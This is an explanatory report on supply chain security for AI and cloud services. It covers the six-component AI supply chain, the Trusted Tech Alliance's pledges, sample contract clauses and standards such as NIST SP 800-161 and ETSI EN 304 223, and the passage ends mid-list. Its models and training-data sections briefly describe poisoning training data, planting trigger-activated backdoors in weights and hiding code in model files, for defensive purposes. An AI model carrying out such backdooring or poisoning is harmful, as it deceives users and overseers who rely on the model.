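# Supply chain security for AI and cloud infrastructure: standards, voluntary commitments and how they have been assessed

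## What supply chain security means for AI and cloud services

Supply chain security means protecting a product or service against tampering, theft or failure that arises through its suppliers or their components. AI and cloud services depend heavily on it because almost no company builds an entire service itself. Chips, firmware, software packages, datasets, trained models and rented computing power come from many firms, each with its own suppliers.

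The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that writes technical guidance, defines *cybersecurity risks throughout the supply chain* in its glossary as any harm that may arise from suppliers, their own supply chains, or what they sell. An attacker can exploit a weakness in a product that travels along the chain or in the chain itself. Boyens, Smith and colleagues (2022) give three examples in *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*, the manual behind that definition. Thieves in another country steal a manufacturer's designs. Another manufacturer runs short of critical parts because ransomware has hit a supplier three tiers down. A chain of stores suffers a massive data breach through its heating and ventilation contractor, which had access to the stores' data-sharing portal.

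### A hospital's chat assistant

Suppose a hospital offers its patients a chat assistant for questions about appointments and medication. The hospital buys the application from a software vendor. The vendor has not trained its own language model, so the application sends each question to a model hosted by another company and shows the patient the reply. That company trained the model on data it gathered, licensed or downloaded, using many software packages that outsiders maintain. The model runs on a cloud platform, quite possibly owned by yet another company. The platform's servers start up from firmware, the low-level software stored on their components. The firmware runs on chips, which include ordinary processors and the AI accelerators that do most of a model's arithmetic.

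The hospital has signed only one contract, with the vendor, and other companies buy everything below the application. Yet each message depends on every layer, so a fault in a lower layer can affect patient care. The model may have learned a wrong dose from training data that someone tampered with. A software package may copy conversations to an outsider, or the cloud platform may go down and make the assistant unavailable.

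### The six components

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security agency, divides the AI supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It published this scheme in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The version from the US partner, the National Security Agency (NSA), is dated 13 March 2026. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) summarises the revision, which added advice on quarantining outside data and testing a model's performance. The agencies also now want organisations to require a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, for AI systems as well as ordinary software.

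Eight agencies agreed on the text, which gives it some weight as expert judgement. But it is still advice, and the agencies don't measure how well it works when organisations follow it. They acknowledge this problem in one place, where they warn that the effectiveness of new security tools can be hard to verify.

**Training data.** The typical failure is data poisoning, in which someone adds harmful examples to the training set and the model learns to perform badly in general or to respond wrongly to one particular feature of its input. Poisoning is hard to spot in large, complex datasets, especially when the attacker tampered with the data at its source. A checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, lets a buyer confirm that the file matches what the publisher released, but it can't reveal whether the data was poisoned before publication. It is unclear how often poisoning happens.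 In its first edition, the Australian Signals Directorate cited research that put the share of organisations affected at around 25%. The same passage in the March edition omits the figure and refers to "several organisations".

**Models.** An attacker can compromise a model through its weights or through the file that contains them. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. An attacker can alter them to plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. To share a trained model, a developer packs the weights and related parts into one portable file, a step known as serialisation, and some file formats can also carry program code. An attacker can add malicious code to such a file and post it on a model-sharing site, and the code runs on the computer of anyone who loads the file. The Australian Signals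 Directorate reports that research from 2025 found such files still getting past the security checks on popular sharing platforms. Developers can prevent this attack by using formats that cannot execute code, which rarely have significant drawbacks, but these formats don't protect against a backdoor in the weights.

AI systems depend on many software libraries, and the attacks on these libraries are mostly familiar. Attackers publish a malicious package with a name one typing error away from a popular one, or they break into the real package. In 2024, attackers broke into a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware too.

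The Australian agency counts infrastructure and hardware as two components in its overview but covers them under one heading, which is why NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand notice of the same guidance, has five headings. The guidance gives their risks only two short paragraphs, compared with several pages on data and models, because the agencies consider most of these risks much the same as those of conventional computing.

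A tampered update is a typical supply chain failure in infrastructure. *Supply chains*, a guidance page for data centre customers from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), describes malware that arrives with a legitimate download from a supplier's website and gives the attacker remote control of the system. The systems at risk in a data centre include building controls and security cameras as well as servers. The hardware weak point specific to AI is the accelerator, which has its own drivers and firmware. Malicious code in that firmware runs beneath the operating system, where ordinary security software has limited ability to detect it. The Australian guidance therefore calls for signed firmware and verified boot, in which the machine checks its start-up software before running it.

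**Third-party services.** The typical failure is a breach at a provider that exposes its customers' data. The breach may come through the provider's own suppliers, an attack on the provider, or computing resources shared among customers. AI services are attractive targets because they collect and keep so much data in one place. In the hospital's case, one store might hold the conversations of every hospital that uses the same vendor.

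### Three aims under one name

The term "supply chain security" covers integrity, confidentiality and continuity. Poisoned data, a backdoor or a tampered update damages integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered a component and that it comes from its stated maker. A breach at a provider damages confidentiality by exposing data or model weights that the provider should have kept secret. An outage, a bankruptcy or an export ban damages continuity by interrupting supply.

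Boyens and colleagues define these ideas separately. They define integrity as guarding products against improper modification and ensuring their "authenticity and pedigree". Resilience, their nearest word for continuity, is the ability to withstand and recover from disruption, whether from an attack, an accident or a natural event. The manual's abstract begins with products that contain malicious functions or are counterfeit, but none of their three opening examples involves tampering. The stolen designs and the store chain's breach concern confidentiality, and the ransomware concerns continuity.

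A measure that serves one of these aims may do nothing for another, or may work against it. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. It helps the hospital's vendor detect an altered software package, but it will not stop the model host from leaking conversations. Signing up a second model host would protect the assistant against an outage at the first, but it would also give one more company access to what patients type.

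A company that promises "supply chain security" without further detail has most likely promised integrity, probably confidentiality, and continuity only if it says so. This is an inference from how official texts use the phrase, not from a count of company promises. The clearest evidence is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), the cyber security law known as NIS2. It lists business continuity and supply chain security as separate required measures, which would be odd if the second already included the first. The Australian guidance tends to support the same reading. Its technical advice is mostly about whether data, models and software are what they should be and how to prevent data leaks, while continuity of supply appears as one item in a list of possible contract terms.

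Some sources also support a wider reading. NIST's manual includes resilience, and the recitals to NIS2, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, call for coordinated assessments of whole supply chains that go well beyond tampering. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 81 to 90* (2022) lists single points of failure, undue influence by a foreign state on suppliers, hidden backdoors, systemic supply disruptions and dependence on one provider. Governments tend to use the wider sense when they worry about an entire sector, but a customer would be unwise to assume that one company's promise uses it too.

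### Who secures what in the cloud

Cloud providers and their customers divide security work under the shared responsibility model. In the usual split described by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit organisation, the provider looks after the physical security of the infrastructure, while the customer secures the services and applications it uses and is ultimately responsible for protecting its own data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) holds both sides accountable in *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024).

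How the customer and the provider divide responsibility for security depends on what the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare computing capacity and installs its own software, so it must secure the operating system and everything above it. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and the customer supplies only its program. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application and has little to secure beyond its accounts, settings and data. eSecurity Planet's *Cloud Security*, a trade-press guide, gives a workable rule of thumb for doubtful cases, which is that a customer who can change a security setting is responsible for it.

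The hospital's assistant needs at least three such lines, between the hospital and the vendor, between the vendor and the model host, and between the model host and the cloud platform. The hospital is a software customer and is responsible for little more than who may log in and what staff enter into the system. The model host may well be an infrastructure customer, responsible for patching operating systems. According to the NSA's list of ten cloud mitigation strategies, security gaps arise when customers assume that the provider is securing something that is actually the customer's responsibility, and the division of responsibility varies by service and sometimes by provider. For example, the hospital may assume that the vendor deletes old conversations while the vendor assumes that the model host does, so the conversations are never deleted.

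### Why the customer cannot look for itself

A cautious hospital might want to inspect all this. It mostly cannot, and better staff or a bigger budget would only partly change that.

If an attacker alters software at its source, the buyer receives it through the proper channel and has no reason to suspect anything. NPSA concludes that nobody can feasibly examine every piece of hardware or software closely enough to find such an attack, so data centre customers rely heavily on their suppliers. AI models are even harder to inspect. Even if a customer has the complete file of weights, nobody can read those numbers the way they would read program code, and a backdoored model passes ordinary tests because it misbehaves only when a specific trigger appears.

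Boyens and colleagues write that buyers see, understand and control less with each tier of suppliers. A packaged product contains smaller commercial or open source products from several tiers down, and updating the package often leaves in place an old component with a known flaw. A buyer can ask its direct supplier to pass requirements further up the chain. But suppliers design commercial products for a global market, extra testing or documentation may raise the price, and a single buyer, such as a hospital, has little bargaining power.

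The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says that the American health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, do not require a cloud provider to document its security practices for a customer or let the customer audit them. A hospital must obtain "satisfactory assurances" in a contract that the provider will safeguard patient data, and the provider is directly liable under the rules if it fails to do so. The hospital has to negotiate for anything more. The law firm Hogan Lovells observes in *New HHS guidance makes clear HIPAA applies in the cloud* that customers increasingly ask for documentation or audit rights. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends audit rights, along with limits on the use of a customer's data for training. An audit right binds only the company that signed the contract, so it does not let a hospital inspect the company that hosts its vendor's model or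 the factory that made the chips.

### From promise to law

Customers cannot inspect the supply chain themselves, so they rely on what suppliers tell them and on what others have checked. These arrangements can be roughly ranked.

Voluntary commitments, the least binding category, are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. The Trusted Tech Alliance, which a group of technology companies formed in February 2026, is an example. Such commitments may be sincere, but their wording is often too general for an outsider to tell whether a given practice breaks them.

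A standard is a published set of requirements or recommendations from a recognised body, against which people can compare actual practice. It is not binding in itself. NIST's manual, for instance, is voluntary for organisations outside government. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and NPSA have written twelve principles for supply chains. The GSMA, the mobile industry's association, classes them as voluntary and self-assessed in *NCSC Supply chain security guidance* (2019).

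In certification, an independent body formally states that a product or organisation meets a named standard. Boyens and colleagues suggest that buyers accept existing certificates as evidence where they fit, such as one for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, because this saves both sides money. They add that a supplier with a clean audit may need a fresh assessment when it develops a new product. The UK government requires suppliers that manage government data at the OFFICIAL classification to hold a certificate from its Cyber Essentials scheme or show equivalent controls, but it warns departments that the scheme does not assure the specific products or services supplied. The hospital's vendor could therefore hold a certificate for its own organisation while reselling a model that nobody has examined.

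The EU's NIS2 directive requires member states to make essential and important organisations manage their cyber risks. *Good Practices for Supply Chain Cybersecurity* (2023), from ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, treats the supply chain as an integral part of that duty. DLA Piper's *NIS2 Directive explained part 3* (2025) remarks on how brief the directive's text on supply chains is. It covers relationships with "direct suppliers or service providers" and requires organisations to consider the vulnerabilities specific to each direct supplier. A hospital within the directive's scope must therefore consider the vulnerabilities of its vendor. The model host and the chip maker are covered only indirectly, through the terms that each company imposes on its own suppliers.

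A law can turn a voluntary standard into a condition of doing business. According to a recital in the European Union's *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* (2022), member states should promote European and international standards where no suitable EU certification scheme exists, and may require certified products and services.

The ladder also leaves out who checks compliance, which matters as much as legal force. A self-declaration is a supplier's own unchecked statement that it meets a requirement, while an independent assessment is a check by a body the supplier does not control. Self-declarations are often at the bottom of the ladder and independent assessments at the top, but HIPAA is an exception. It is law, with liability behind it, yet the hospital must collect only a signed assurance from its cloud provider. A company that has made only a voluntary promise can invite an outside assessor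 and publish the result, and a customer would learn more from that than from the signed assurance.

There are several kinds of evidence on whether companies keep such promises. Technical analysis can establish what a signature, a component list or a report from a chip would prove if everyone used it correctly. Controlled experiments can show that an attack or a defence works under conditions the researchers chose. Reports of real attacks cover the failures that somebody noticed and was willing to publish. Measurements and surveys indicate how common a practice is, though companies answering surveys are usually describing themselves. Some researchers score what companies disclose, which measures openness more directly than security. Auditors, certifiers and government inspectors examine companies' practices most directly, but only within a scope set beforehand.

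## What companies have promised

Fifteen technology companies announced the Trusted Tech Alliance at the Munich Security Conference on 13 February 2026. Between them they work at most of the layers beneath the hospital's chat assistant. The launch release (Trusted Tech Alliance, 2026) lists two AI developers, Anthropic and Cohere, and three large American cloud providers, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Nscale provides computing infrastructure for AI. Ericsson and Nokia make telecoms equipment, while NTT, Jio Platforms and Cassava Technologies run networks and digital services. Rapidus is a Japanese chipmaker and SAP a German software company. The other two signatories are Saab, a Swedish defence company, and Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate.

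The launch release gave fifteen companies from ten countries, but some reports count sixteen members. The additional member is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the circuits on chips. *Trusted Tech Alliance*, an article on the German technology news site heise, dates ASML's joining to 16 February. Microsoft (2026) published a list of sixteen on the same day, and Jiji Press' *Microsoft, NTT, Others to Form Tech Alliance* (2026) reported sixteen companies from eleven countries.

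Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI accelerators, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, are on neither list. Neither company has promised anything through the alliance, so its members can influence them only through the contracts they sign as customers. The text's wording about suppliers therefore matters most here.

### The text of the alliance's promise

The signatories agreed on five principles. The first asks members to run their companies openly and ethically. The second asks them to be open about their operations and to build products securely, and its title includes the words "Independent Assessment". The third, "Robust Supply Chain and Security Oversight", covers suppliers. The fourth calls for a digital ecosystem that is resilient and open to all, and the fifth for members to respect the rule of law and protect data. Total Telecom's *Global tech giants combine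 to create Trusted Tech Alliance* lists the same five, taken from the alliance's website.

The release explains what the principles require in two sentences. On suppliers, the Trusted Tech Alliance commits its members to "contractually binding security and quality assurances with suppliers" and to holding those suppliers to "strong global security standards". The commitment on contracts is more concrete than most language of this kind, because an outsider with access to the contracts could check whether the assurances exist. But a member could meet it with a weak assurance, as long as the supplier signed it. The commitment on standards is supposed to determine how strong those assurances must be, but the signatories name no standard.

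Neither sentence covers continuity of supply. Resilience appears in the principle about the digital ecosystem, while the supplier assurances concern "security and quality". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, is plainer about this in its *Principles to Establishing Trust in ICT Suppliers*, where it asks suppliers of information and communications technology to secure the stability of supply and prepare business continuity plans. If the hospital's model host went bankrupt, the Chamber's wording would at least be relevant, but it is hard to find anything in the alliance's supplier promise that would apply.

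Independent assessment is the most interesting of the alliance's terms and also the least developed. It appears in the title of a principle but not in the two sentences that explain it. The signatories don't name an assessor, set a date for a first assessment or say whether anyone will publish the results. The word "verifiable" occurs four times in the release, three of them in statements by executives. GZERO Media's *Can tech rebuild trust* paraphrases Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as calling for independent assessments and "real accountability" at the Munich launch.

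The signatories could mean at least three things. They could mean the certification audits that large cloud providers already undergo, in which case the promise adds little. They could mean that customers may send in their own assessors, which would help a hospital that has no audit rights. Or they could mean that somebody will audit each member against the five principles. The last reading fits the word "accountability" best, but it would need an auditor and a published test, and the release mentions neither. Google Cloud's representative describes the principles as ones "we already adhere to", which suggests that at least one signatory did not expect to change much.

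The release also contains no penalties, complaints procedure, reporting duty or rule for expelling a member. The alliance plans to admit more "like-minded" companies, again without a stated entry test. Breaking the commitments might still have consequences elsewhere. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, can act against a company that deceives the public about its security. It has to show that a statement was misleading, which is much easier with "we encrypt all customer data" than with "strong global security standards". The hospital cannot sue over a principle that is not in its own contract.

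### Other promises, before and since

The Charter of Trust is the initiative most similar to the alliance. Siemens and partners including Airbus, Allianz and IBM signed it at the same Munich conference in February 2018. One of its ten principles is responsibility throughout the digital supply chain. The following year the members agreed baseline security requirements for suppliers, and Siemens began adding them to new supplier contracts as a binding clause, primarily for suppliers of security-critical components. The Trusted Tech Alliance has promised roughly the same step but has not yet shown that it has taken it. Siemens can enforce the clause, but outsiders can't see the contracts or how Siemens responds to breaches, so they have to rely on what Siemens tells them.

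The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which Microsoft and 33 other companies launched in April 2018, is mostly about the signatories' own products. According to its website, they commit to protecting products against exploitation "during their development, design, distribution and use". Including distribution is useful because it covers tampered updates delivered through legitimate downloads. Development arguably covers components that a supplier had already compromised. But the signatories don't promise to require anything of their suppliers, and nobody is assigned to check either commitment or penalize breaches.

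In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary AI commitments at the White House. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them. The one most relevant to supply chain security was to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights from theft, which concerns confidentiality within each company. The companies also promised that independent experts would help test their models before release. These testers examine how a model behaves and would not normally learn whether a firmware supplier protects its signing keys.

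The Open Secure AI Alliance has a similar name to the Munich group but a rather different purpose. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses*, reports that more than 40 technology companies launched it on 26 July 2026 to develop open-source tools and techniques for cyber defence with AI, and used the launch to oppose calls to restrict access to open AI models. Ticong (2026), in *Nvidia Forms Open Secure AI Alliance Without Top AI Labs*, describes the aim as shared protections for companies' AI agents and systems.

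Its membership overlaps only partly with the Munich group's. Evertiq's *Nvidia leder ny global säkerhetsallians för AI, men OpenAI, Google* (2026), a Swedish trade report, counts over 30 members, including Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Adobe, Siemens and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join. By October the members included the AI companies Mistral and Hugging Face, and Nvidia said that "hundreds and hundreds" more were being vetted, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026).

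These companies have announced joint engineering work and a position on policy. If the engineering goes well, the hospital's vendor might get better free tools for checking software. An outsider could judge that fairly easily by seeing whether the tools appear and whether anyone uses them, but would learn little from this about how Nvidia or Siemens treats its own suppliers.

Microsoft has signed four of these five texts, but several of the promises overlap and may all describe the same existing practice, so a buyer who counts signatures could give it too much credit. Only two of the texts, the Charter of Trust and the Trusted Tech Alliance, focus mainly on a company's dealings with its suppliers.

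### Turning the promise into a clause

An auditor who had to test whether a company holds its suppliers to "strong global security standards" could not begin without more information. The phrase leaves open at least these points:

- Which standard. One candidate is ISO 27001, which the hospital's vendor might hold. The Open Group's *Developing Open Standards and Certification Programs to Help Assure Product Integrity* describes a different one, which covers product integrity and supply chain security and became an ISO standard in 2015. A supplier could meet either and fail the other.
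- Which suppliers. A cloud provider buys from chipmakers and also from caterers. It is tempting to leave out the caterers, but the store chain in the opening example of NIST's manual lost its data through a heating contractor.
- How far down the chain. techUK's *Supply Chain Security In Practice* (2026), a guide from the British technology trade association, urges companies to look beyond "Tier 1", the direct suppliers that buyers have traditionally monitored. The alliance's wording would allow a member to stop there.
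- What proof. Linford and Szakal (2022), in *O-TTPS Overview*, a presentation on the Open Group's standard, separate evidence that a supplier has documented its processes from evidence that it actually carries them out. A folder of policies satisfies only the first requirement.
- What happens when a supplier fails.

Official guidance already helps with some of this. Britain's NCSC and NPSA, the agencies behind the twelve supply chain principles, advise organisations to set minimum security requirements, build security into contracts and require their suppliers to do the same. NIST's manual is more specific. A passage reproduced in the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security controls, recommends that supplier agreements include access control policies covering both physical access and access through computer systems. It also recommends that prime contractors pass this requirement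 down to the relevant subcontractors, a practice called flow-down.

Suppose a member of the alliance operates the cloud platform that the hospital's assistant runs on, and buys accelerators whose firmware comes from the chip supplier. Someone at the supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, could sign a malicious firmware update, and the servers would accept it because the signature is genuine. The following clause, which is an illustration and not taken from a real contract, is meant to guard against that.

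1. This clause applies to every supplier whose firmware runs on the company's production servers.
2. The supplier shall hold a current ISO 27001 certificate whose scope includes the teams and systems that build and sign the firmware.
3. The supplier shall allow only named staff to use the signing keys, shall review the list of names every 90 days, and shall keep a log of every use.
4. The supplier shall place the same duties on any subcontractor that writes, builds or signs part of the firmware, and shall require that subcontractor to do likewise.
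5. Once a year, an assessor whom the company appoints and the supplier does not control shall examine the written procedure, the lists of names and the logs for the previous twelve months.
6. If the assessor finds a breach, the supplier shall correct it within 30 days. Until it has done so, the company shall install no new firmware from that supplier except urgent security fixes that the company has examined separately.

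An auditor can now check the commitment. Suppose the servers run firmware from 40 suppliers. The auditor counts the suppliers on the servers themselves, because the purchasing department's list may omit one whose firmware came inside another company's product. She finds the required clause in 37 of the 40 contracts. One of those 37 suppliers has a list of authorised staff that names twelve people, but the log shows that fourteen people used the signing key in March. The missing clauses are the company's failure and the unauthorised use of the key is the supplier's, and the auditor can establish both without deciding what "strong" means.

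The process evidence and the implementation evidence support different conclusions here. The supplier with fourteen users had a written procedure, so it would have passed a check of documents alone.

The company may be unable to get a dominant chipmaker to agree to the clause, and it can hardly stop buying accelerators in protest. The flow-down in item four weakens further down the supply chain, because the company must rely on the supplier to enforce the terms. Item six needs the exception for urgent fixes because delaying an update can leave a known flaw in place, but a careless supplier could try to push every update through that exception.

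The clause is also narrow. An attacker who inserted malicious code into the firmware before the signing stage would get past item three, even if every name on the list was in order. The certificate in item two should reduce that risk, but only in a general way. A company would need many such clauses to cover all six components of the AI supply chain, and an attacker would look for whichever one it missed. This is probably the best reason to want a broad principle as well, since a supplier that meets the exact terms of its contract but ignores an obvious vulnerability has still failed to meet a strong security standard.

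### The case for broad principles

Companies can agree on principles more quickly than on detailed requirements. The Open Group released the first version of its supplier standard in April 2013, and ISO approved a version of it almost two and a half years later, in September 2015, even though the text already existed. The Munich signatories would have taken a long time to draft requirements that suited a telecoms manufacturer, an AI developer and a chipmaker equally. In its statement, Microsoft argues that companies must act because governments often can't work together on these problems in a volatile political climate.

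Principles also apply across borders more easily than laws do. The hospital's assistant might depend on a model from Canada, servers in Sweden and chips from Japan, and no single legislature covers all of those. The alliance addresses this by applying the same commitments regardless of a supplier's nationality. Jiji Press reported that Smith told reporters in Munich that governments are "turning inward" and are tempted to rely only on companies within their own borders. He argued that this would cut them off from the best technology.

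The strongest argument for voluntary commitments seems to be that large buyers can obtain assurances from suppliers through contracts, without new legislation. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft have bargaining power that a hospital lacks. If sixteen large buyers ask for the same assurances, a supplier has good reason to meet them once and offer the result to all its customers, including those who would never have obtained such terms alone.

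That last argument is the best one for the alliance, but it depends on the buyers asking for the same thing. If each member picks its own "strong global security standard", a supplier to all sixteen could face sixteen questionnaires and may well spend its effort on paperwork. There is also no benefit if the members' contracts already included such terms before February 2026. Outsiders can't check this because the signatories published no description of their earlier practices.

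### Objections, and how far they go

Several trade journalists think the members of the Trusted Tech Alliance have a commercial motive. TelecomTV's *Ericsson, Nokia, NTT join Trusted Tech Alliance* counts 15 mentions of security and six of sovereignty in the launch release and concludes that the members see a chance to grow their businesses amid global tensions. It also notes that the launch came only weeks after the EU unveiled plans for a crackdown on high-risk suppliers, and takes China to be the unspoken subject. *Två svenska teknikbolag i nya säkerhetsalliansen*, in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, notes that no founding member comes from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It describes the alliance as a way to package the members' products into a joint offering and win market share. TechRadar's *Microsoft launches 'Trusted Tech Alliance' to try and restore some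 faith* describes the alliance as an attempt to appease customers who worry about who controls their data.

The members are fairly open about their commercial motives. In their release, they promise jobs and economic growth, and according to Jiji Press they fear that Europe's move away from American technology could distort competition. A commercial motive doesn't make their promises false, since a company that sells trust has a reason to be trustworthy if customers can tell whether it is. But without a test, a company gets the commercial benefit as soon as it signs, whether or not it changes any of its contracts. The motive is therefore a concern mainly when the promises can't be tested.

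A second complaint comes from Europe. According to the article on heise, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic are subject to the US Cloud Act, which can oblige American providers to hand over data wherever they store it. A voluntary pledge cannot override that law. The article also cites the OSB Alliance, a German open-source business association, which warned against "sovereignty washing" of government platforms, meaning selling a service as independent when a foreign government can still access it.

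This is right, but it concerns only one of the three aims. A court order for patient conversations threatens confidentiality but has no bearing on whether the cloud provider checks its firmware supplier, so a European hospital could sensibly distrust the alliance on confidentiality and still welcome it on supplier checks. US corporations are four of the sixteen members, but they run three of the largest cloud platforms, so the article's claim that they dominate is fair enough for a customer choosing where to keep its data.

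The principle about the rule of law and data protection looks awkward because a provider that received an American order to disclose data protected by European law might have to break one law to obey the other. The signatories don't say which they would choose. Two of the statements that came with the launch are also somewhat at odds, since Smith says that nationality is beside the point and Anthropic's representative speaks of supporting "American AI leadership".

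The alliance has the most trouble answering the objection that it has published no test. TelecomTV remarks that the members already know how hard it is to enforce ethical conduct inside a large company, and ethical conduct is only one of the five principles. A defender could reply that the members' businesses differ too much for a common test, since a maker of lithography machines and a provider of chat models share few practices.

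On 13 November 2026 the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, part of Purdue University in the United States, launched a scheme for scoring technology companies in 15 sectors, including semiconductors, biotechnology and hypersonics. *The Global Trusted Tech Standard* (Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, 2026) outlines the method. Assessors first check eight disqualifying conditions, drawn from sanctions lists, export-control registers, forced-labour enforcement and official attributions of cyber attacks. A company that meets any of these conditions fails. The assessors score the remaining companies on 17 criteria and combine the results into a number from 0 to 100. Where democracies regulate the same risk differently, the assessors add a note to the score but do not lower it.

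The published test has limits as a test of supply chains. Security and responsibility make up 15% of the score, compared with 35% for technology governance and 25% each for legal matters and transparency. If the four parts are added together, a company could earn nothing for security and still score 85. The institute says that assessors can verify 90% of the standard from public sources. That makes the scores easier for others to check, but contracts with suppliers are mostly confidential, so the scheme can reveal little about the alliance's main promise.

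Its independence is open to question too. The 19-member board that approves changes to the criteria and weights includes an executive of NTT and the head of Jigsaw, a Google business. Both corporate groups have signed the Trusted Tech Alliance. These ties are relevant to buyers who might treat a high score for either group as an independent judgment, although two members can't decide a vote alone and outside experts with no ties to any large technology company are hard to find.

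The alliance could address most of this while keeping its broad principles. It could publish a short list of standards for members to choose from and let an outside assessor read a sample of supplier contracts in confidence. A yearly figure for each member, such as the share of firmware suppliers whose contracts contain a testable clause, would be enough to show whether the promise had changed anything.

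## What the written standards require

A member of the Trusted Tech Alliance that wanted to name its "strong global security standards" could choose from many published texts. Some cover a company's dealings with suppliers in general, and others cover a single product, an AI system or a cloud service. They also differ in how much they require. Standards bodies usually write "shall" for a requirement, which a company must meet to claim conformity, and "should" for a recommendation, which it can decline, so a promise to conform to a standard commits a company only to its requirements.

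### Managing suppliers in general

NIST's manual, SP 800-161, has the widest scope. Boyens and colleagues dropped the 2015 edition's phrase "ICT supply chain" because cyber risks can enter through any supplier, including one that sells no technology. The manual is built around specific security measures called controls, some of which are fairly concrete. P-SSCRM, a framework that matches software supply chain tasks to other standards, links the manual's provenance control to suppliers delivering a record of where the software came from and a bill of materials. It links security terms in contracts to seven controls.

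A company can follow the manual without doing all of this. Boyens and colleagues expect each organisation to tailor the practices to its size, resources and risks. They sort the practices by priority into foundational, sustaining and enabling, but offer no specific roadmap or certificate. A company that says it follows SP 800-161 therefore gives a buyer little information unless it also lists the controls it chose. The manual does include milestones for companies that want to be a trustworthy source of supply for their customers, and a member of the alliance could publish its progress against those.

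The manual runs to more than 300 pages, and few hospitals will work through it. In July 2026 NIST released a quick-start guide, SP 1326, on the minimum research a buyer should reasonably do. NIST's news page, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management*, also lists June 2026 guidance on writing supply chain risk plans for individual systems.

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 27036, a series on supplier relationships. Part 2 contains requirements for buyers and suppliers, from planning a purchase to ending the contract. Part 3 gives guidance on hardware, software and services, and Part 4 gives guidance on cloud services. Companies generally use the series as a guide and seek certification under ISO/IEC 27001.

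NIST and the ISO/IEC committee did not write these documents with training data or model weights in mind. The documents also rely heavily on agreements between buyers and suppliers, which are of little use when a company downloads something for free from a provider it has no agreement with.

### Keeping products genuine

ISO/IEC's *Open Trusted Technology Provider Standard (O-TTPS)* (2023) is the second edition of the Open Group's supplier standard. It addresses the threats of maliciously tainted and counterfeit commercial hardware and software. A maliciously tainted product comes from the real maker through an authorised channel but has been tampered with, such as an accelerator card whose firmware was altered at the factory. A counterfeit product comes from another source or through an unauthorised channel and is sold as genuine, such as a relabelled card from an unauthorised dealer.

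The requirements cover product development, secure engineering and supply chain security, across seven phases from design and sourcing to disposal. They apply to a maker's own work and to the outside components and manufacturing it depends on. According to the standard, a maker can't fully deal with threats outside its control, such as a fake circuit board from a company it has never dealt with, although security labels on its genuine products may help.

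The edition matters to anyone relying on a certificate. The 2023 edition made at least eight supply chain provisions mandatory that were optional in 2018, so a supplier could have met every requirement of the 2018 edition without following any of them. A contract clause that names the standard without a year does not rule this out.

The Open Group certifies suppliers, makers and integrators under the standard. Its assessors check an organisation's procedures and do not test individual products. A certified maker can still ship a tampered card, though it should be less likely to.

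The most important provision for cloud companies in the ISO/IEC text excludes "the operation or hosting infrastructure of online services" from this version, although the standard can apply to products that those services use. AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft could therefore usefully hold suppliers of servers and network equipment to the standard, but it does not cover the platform that runs the hospital's chat assistant. It also excludes guidance for buyers, except for advice to demand certified suppliers and avoid the grey market.

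The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a US trade body, has a competing standard, SCS 9001. Andrews and Lozada's *Establishing Trust* describes it as a quality management system with measurable processes, including secure development, testing, reporting, and tracing hardware and software. The paper criticizes earlier international principles for trustworthy telecoms suppliers because they contained no specific criteria that anyone could independently measure and certify.

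TIA goes further than the Open Group by looking at who controls a supplier. Andrews and Lozada describe principles that TIA was still adding to the standard when they wrote. Under these, a company attests that no government ultimately controls it, that no law obliges it to host units of a political party, and that a registered firm audits its accounts. Many Chinese companies would find these tests hard to pass. The tests are in tension with the alliance's promise to apply the same commitments whatever a supplier's nationality, although a defender could say that they concern control, not nationality. They also depend partly on self-declaration, and Andrews and Lozada accept that judgments of trust are qualitative.

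Neither product standard helps much with poisoned data. The Open Group's standard defines a component as hardware or software, so a model might qualify if a maker ships it inside a product, but a dataset is neither.

### ETSI's standard for AI systems

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) comes closest to a supply chain standard written for AI. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standard. Its 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

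According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the standard builds on two British government documents, and reviewers from the standards bodies of more than 30 European countries commented on it. Its companion guide includes a worked example of a hospital chatbot for health advice and appointments. ETSI expects the standard to support the security provisions of the EU's AI Act, but the Estonian catalogue doesn't yet show a legal link. Its entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation for the standard.

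Principle 7, "Secure the supply chain", has six provisions, all of which use "shall". ETSI addresses them to developers, who create or adapt a model, and to system operators, who put it into use.

- Provision 5.2.3-1: developers and operators follow secure software supply chain processes. ETSI doesn't define these processes. It points to a US government page on bills of materials, but only as background reading that conformity does not require.
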